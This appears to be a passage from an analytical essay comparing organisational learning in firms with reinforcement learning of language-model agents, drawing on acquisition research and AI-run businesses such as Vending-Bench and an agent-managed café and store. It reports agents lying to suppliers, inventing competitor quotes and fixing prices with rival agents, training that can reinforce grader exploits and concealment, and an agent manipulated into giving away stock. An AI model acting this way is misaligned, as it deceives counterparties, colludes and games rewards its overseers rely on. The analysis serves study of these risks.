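Which findings about firms carry over to agents depends on differences in how the two can learn. The example bank could not follow the plan for the 300-action agent, because it can't try one stage of an acquisition four times and continue from the best attempt. However, the bank's staff can argue about why a deal went wrong, while a policy update involves no such discussion.

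### What each learner can do

| Who has it | Ability | Mislearning it weakens | Mislearning it can strengthen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training run | Repeating a task many times | Lessons from lucky or unlucky results | Exploiting flaws in the grader |
| Training run | Restarting from a saved state | Credit for the wrong action | Habits that work only from the chosen starting points |
| Training run | Running controlled variants | Superstitions about the behaviours tested | Neglect of behaviours nobody thought to test |
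| Training run | Recording every action | Undetected cheating | Concealment, if the checks affect the reward |
| Firm | Discussing causes | Lessons from results with an obvious outside cause | Blame that fits what people already believed |
| Firm | Remembering single cases | Forgetting rare disasters | The hot stove effect |
| Firm | Staff with goals of their own | Fixation on the measure | Gaming for personal gain |

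A bank that does only ten deals learns little from them, but having so few also makes it unlikely to stumble on a rare loophole. If one attempt in 10,000 exploits a flaw in the grader by accident, the chance of at least one exploit is 0.1 percent in ten attempts and about 80 percent in 100 training updates of 160 attempts each. Training then reinforces whatever the agent did in that attempt. Having few attempts protects firms less than this, since their employees can also find loopholes by reading the bonus plan.

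The length of a complete record also limits its usefulness. A batch of 160 attempts with 300 actions each contains 48,000 actions, and a person checking one a minute would need 800 hours. Developers therefore have to leave most of the reading to other models, which make mistakes too.

Firms can ignore a result when they know it had an outside cause. If a flood closes the town where the bank has just bought branches, its managers won't conclude that they chose the wrong branches. By contrast, a policy update makes every action in a failed attempt less likely, even if the attempt failed because the test server crashed. Developers can discard such attempts, which brings human judgement about causes into training. That judgement helps only if people's theories are roughly right, and the carmaker's managers wrongly convinced themselves that their engineers were to blame.

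People at a bank may remember one disastrous loan for decades. But when an agent is trained with a pass-or-fail reward, an attempt that wipes out a customer database gets the same zero as one that leaves a small bug, and it is only one attempt in the batch. Developers can penalize the disaster more heavily, but only if they anticipated it or noticed it in the record.

The difference in goals matters most for research on pay. The salespeople Larkin studied wanted money before anyone designed their commissions. A language model also has tendencies before reinforcement learning, but that training changes them directly. Studies of bonuses are therefore better evidence about which unmeasured work will suffer than about what goal an agent will end up with.

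### How good the evidence on firms is

If experience usually taught firms the wrong lessons, experienced acquirers should do worse than beginners. Langosch and Tumlinson found little sign of this in their meta-analysis of 89 acquisition studies. They averaged the studies in 44 different groupings, and all 22 of the statistically significant averages showed a positive relation between experience and performance. The groupings overlap, though, so these aren't 22 independent results. In 41 of the individual studies, the relation was zero or negative. The average was also zero for studies confined to a single industry, as Zollo's study of banks was.

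The studies disagree partly because most are too small to detect the overall correlation of 0.03 reliably. That would take about 8,700 deals, and only two of the 89 studies had that many. Three studies that Zollo wrote alone or with colleagues found correlations of 0.14, −0.15 and −0.17. But Langosch and Tumlinson estimate that 77 percent of the variation among the studies reflects real differences between them rather than chance.

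One of those differences may be how complicated the deals were. In studies that covered several industries, crossed borders and used company accounts or similar measures of performance, the correlation was 0.14, compared with 0.01 in the rest. If confusing situations led to superstition, we would expect the opposite. However, Langosch and Tumlinson combined these features after seeing the results for each, and about half of the studies in the group relied on managers' questionnaires. Zollo found that managers' ratings of their deals were almost unrelated to later returns.

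The choice of deals can also hide a real benefit of experience. Suppose possible targets would bring a buyer anywhere from \$0 to \$12 million, with all amounts equally likely. Integrating a target costs a beginner \$8 million and an experienced buyer \$4 million. The beginner buys only targets worth more than \$8 million, which bring in \$10 million on average. The experienced buyer buys any target worth more than \$4 million, so its purchases bring in only \$8 million on average. Experience seems to hurt if we compare what the targets bring in. If we compare profits, the experienced buyer is ahead by \$2 million per deal, which is still only half of what experience saves it. Training avoids this problem when developers assign the same tasks to every version of an agent.

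Other influences can bias the estimates in either direction. A firm that buys often may be integrating several companies at once, and a study that ignores this will attribute the effects of overload to experience. *A Meta‐Analytic Integration of Acquisition Performance Prediction* (2021) lists 16 predictors of how acquisitions perform, including the premium paid and the cultural distance between the two firms' countries. Comparing each buyer only with itself over time would control for all lasting differences between buyers, but only two of the 89 studies did this.

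The meta-analysis measures straight-line relations, so it can't confirm or rule out the U-shaped relation with experience that Haleblian and Finkelstein reported. It also doesn't test Zollo's confidence trap, which concerns how highly managers rate their past deals as well as how many they have made.

A larger study has since used firms' complete acquisition histories, including small deals that other researchers often leave out. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Learning by Doing in Mergers and Acquisitions* (2022) describes a sample of 20,663 acquisitions by 4,536 US firms between 1994 and 2019, an average of fewer than five per firm. The study itself, *Learning-by-doing*, reports that firms buying outside their own industry did better if they already had experience in the target's industry, especially when that industry was very uncertain. The researchers attribute this to a better choice of targets.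 The result suggests that experience helps when it is relevant to the task, which is a reason to train agents on tasks like those they will face later.

Findings about judgement and pay have firmer support than those about acquisitions. Aiyer and colleagues replicated outcome bias, and Pierce and colleagues assigned bonus schemes at random. Simulations are weaker evidence of what firms do, because a change in assumptions can reverse the result. Moderate staff turnover helped March's simulated organization but harmed the one that Denrell and colleagues built, where each person depended on what the next one knew. These simulations show how turnover could affect learning, but not how often real firms are in either situation.

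### Theories with shared origins

Agreement between research on firms and research on agents is less impressive because the two fields did not develop separately. *Organizations as Artificial Intelligences* (Csaszar and Steinberger, 2022) reviews more than 100 works of organization theory that depend explicitly on ideas from AI. One such idea is the aspiration level. The version that James March and Herbert Simon proposed in 1958 works much like a thermostat holding a set temperature. Norbert Wiener had developed the mathematics of such feedback systems. Simon knew his work, and he and March used the same kind of equations and diagrams.

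Simon also attended the summer workshop at Dartmouth College that gave artificial intelligence its name. So did Arthur Samuel, whose checkers program used an early form of temporal-difference learning. Denrell and colleagues later took the learning rule for their simulated organization from Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning. The idea of superstitious learning came from psychology, and Zollo traces it to Skinner's work with pigeons.

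Research on organizations also influenced AI. Simon credited his AI work on problem-solving to his earlier research on how people in organizations make decisions. Edward Feigenbaum, who helped develop expert systems, had worked as a research assistant for Simon and Richard Cyert when they were modelling business decisions, which required them to draw on managers' knowledge.

When a simulated organization and a language-model agent both learn faster by passing value back from the goal to earlier steps, researchers have applied one idea twice, so the shared result isn't independent support for a theory of how real firms learn. Observations such as Larkin's sales records are more independent because no learning model generated them, although theory still influenced what researchers looked for.

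### Agents that run simulated businesses

The nearest direct evidence comes from putting language-model agents in charge of businesses. Vending-Bench, a benchmark released in February 2025 by the AI safety start-up Andon Labs, has an agent run a simulated vending-machine business. Every model had some runs that went badly wrong, according to the news site The Decoder. Typically, an agent acted as if an order had arrived when it hadn't, then got stuck in a loop or gave up. These failures occurred regardless of the size of the model's context window, the amount of text it can take into account at once.

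The second version of Vending-Bench covers a full simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers and delays. Its main score is an average over five runs (Epoch AI, *Vending-Bench 2*). A run lasts 2,000 turns, compared with 175 or fewer for the other benchmarks listed in *Vending-Bench*, a talk by Andon Labs co-founder Petersson (2026). Those 2,000 turns are almost seven times the number of actions the example software agent takes.

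*MerchantBench* comes closer to the bank's problem with delay. Its agents run an online store for 365 simulated days, choosing from 98,843 real product records. They learn about supplier problems promptly but find out only later how their orders turned out, so they have to revisit earlier decisions. *MerchantBench* tested eight models with two kinds of surrounding software, in 48 runs. The best combination of model and software ended the year with 27.3 percent of the human participants' average net assets.

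Some agents also cheated. In Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store*, Andon's co-founder Lukas Petersson discusses simulations in which Claude models lied to suppliers, invented quotes from competitors and fixed prices with rival agents far more often than other leading models. GPT-5.5 was "basically clean" and still won a round of the competitive version by charging less. The comparison doesn't show whether rewards in training caused the cheating, because the models' training differed in many ways.

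### A café, a store and some vending machines

Agents have also run real businesses. RDCO's notes on the benchmark, *Vending-Bench* (2026), describe Anthropic's Project Vend, in which Claude ran an office shop. By August 2025, Andon Labs had installed seven vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). Agents chose the products, prices and suppliers, and could pay Andon Labs for physical work such as restocking.

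Real customers can behave in ways a simulation leaves out. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) describes an AI-run vending machine that went bankrupt after Wall Street Journal reporters manipulated it into giving away its entire stock.

Andon Labs then opened a café in Stockholm in mid-April 2026. Its manager, Mona, is an agent based on Google's Gemini and started with a budget of \$21,000. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reported that about four weeks after opening, the café had \$5,700 in sales and had spent more than \$16,000 of the budget. The article's headline said the agent was driving the café out of business. Three days later, PYMNTS published *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026).

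At that stage the results could support either headline, because much of the spending may have been on setup and some early customers may have come out of curiosity. By November, most days brought fewer than ten purchases. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reported that on many days, running the model cost at least as much as the café took in. Learning from so few sales is slow. If a new menu raised purchases from ten a day to eleven, Mona would need about 165 days with each menu to detect the difference.

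Most of Mona's reported mistakes, however, were failures of execution rather than learning. It ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. It bought too much bread on some days and ordered too late to get any on others. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs told reporters that Mona forgets past orders once they leave its context window. Without that record, an agent can't draw any lesson from its sales, right or wrong.

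A larger context window may not fix this, given what happened in the first Vending-Bench. In their survey of long tasks, Chen and colleagues distinguish an agent from its harness, the software that handles its tools and memory, and note that the harness often limits how long a task the agent can complete. Andon Labs could test whether poor memory caused Mona's unnecessary orders by showing it a current stock list before every order. If they stopped, memory was the problem. If Mona had the list and still bought too much bread every Saturday because bread had once sold out on a sunny Saturday, it would have learned something false.

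The same distinction applies to Luna, an agent based on Claude that manages Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco. In August 2026, Luna decided to dismiss an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten the policy it wrote. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) reports that people reviewed the decision and carried it out, and adds that agents have difficulty acting without direct prompts. Such help makes results harder to interpret, because a good month might be due to the people who stepped in.

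It is unclear what would count as success for the shop. According to the Slashdot summary of a newspaper's visit in September, it had no customers and was losing money fast. But Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the shop except as marketing for Andon Labs. If he is right, the shop could lose money and still succeed by attracting press coverage.

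All these businesses show how well an existing model does the work, but they are not evidence of what an agent would learn if its developers used profits as the reward.

### When training resembles running a firm

If a developer trained an agent on the monthly profits of real cafés, using 160 cafés per update, 100 updates would take more than eight years. Each update would cost up to \$3.4 million if it needed 160 new cafés with Mona's starting budget. Opening more cafés would provide more results per update, but each update would still take a month.

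The cafés would also be on different streets with different customers, so the developer would no longer be comparing attempts at the same task. A café might make a high profit because it is next to a station. The developer could randomly assign versions of the agent to cafés, but would need many cafés per version for the differences in location to average out.

If the economy changed over time, the agent would also face the bank's problem with booms. Comparing cafés in the same month removes a boom's effect on everyone's sales, but not its effect on which strategy works best. If ordering extra stock pays only in a boom, 160 cafés in a boom will all provide evidence for it, and the agent may have learned to do it by the time the boom ends.

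The developer could still restore an earlier version of the agent, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview, but this would not undo the agent's effects on the cafés. If the agent had lied to their suppliers, the next version would have to deal with suppliers who now expected to be cheated.

Some of the advantages of training would remain. Every café would leave a full record of the agent's decisions, and an update based on one café's results would reach all the others at once. Petersson also describes how the operating histories of Andon's businesses can be turned into repeatable evaluations. A developer could recreate Mona's situation just before the glove order, let an agent decide 16 times and count how often it bought thousands of gloves. This works because the records show that the café didn't need the gloves. It works less well for a decision to raise the price of coffee, because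 the records don't show how many customers would have stayed away.
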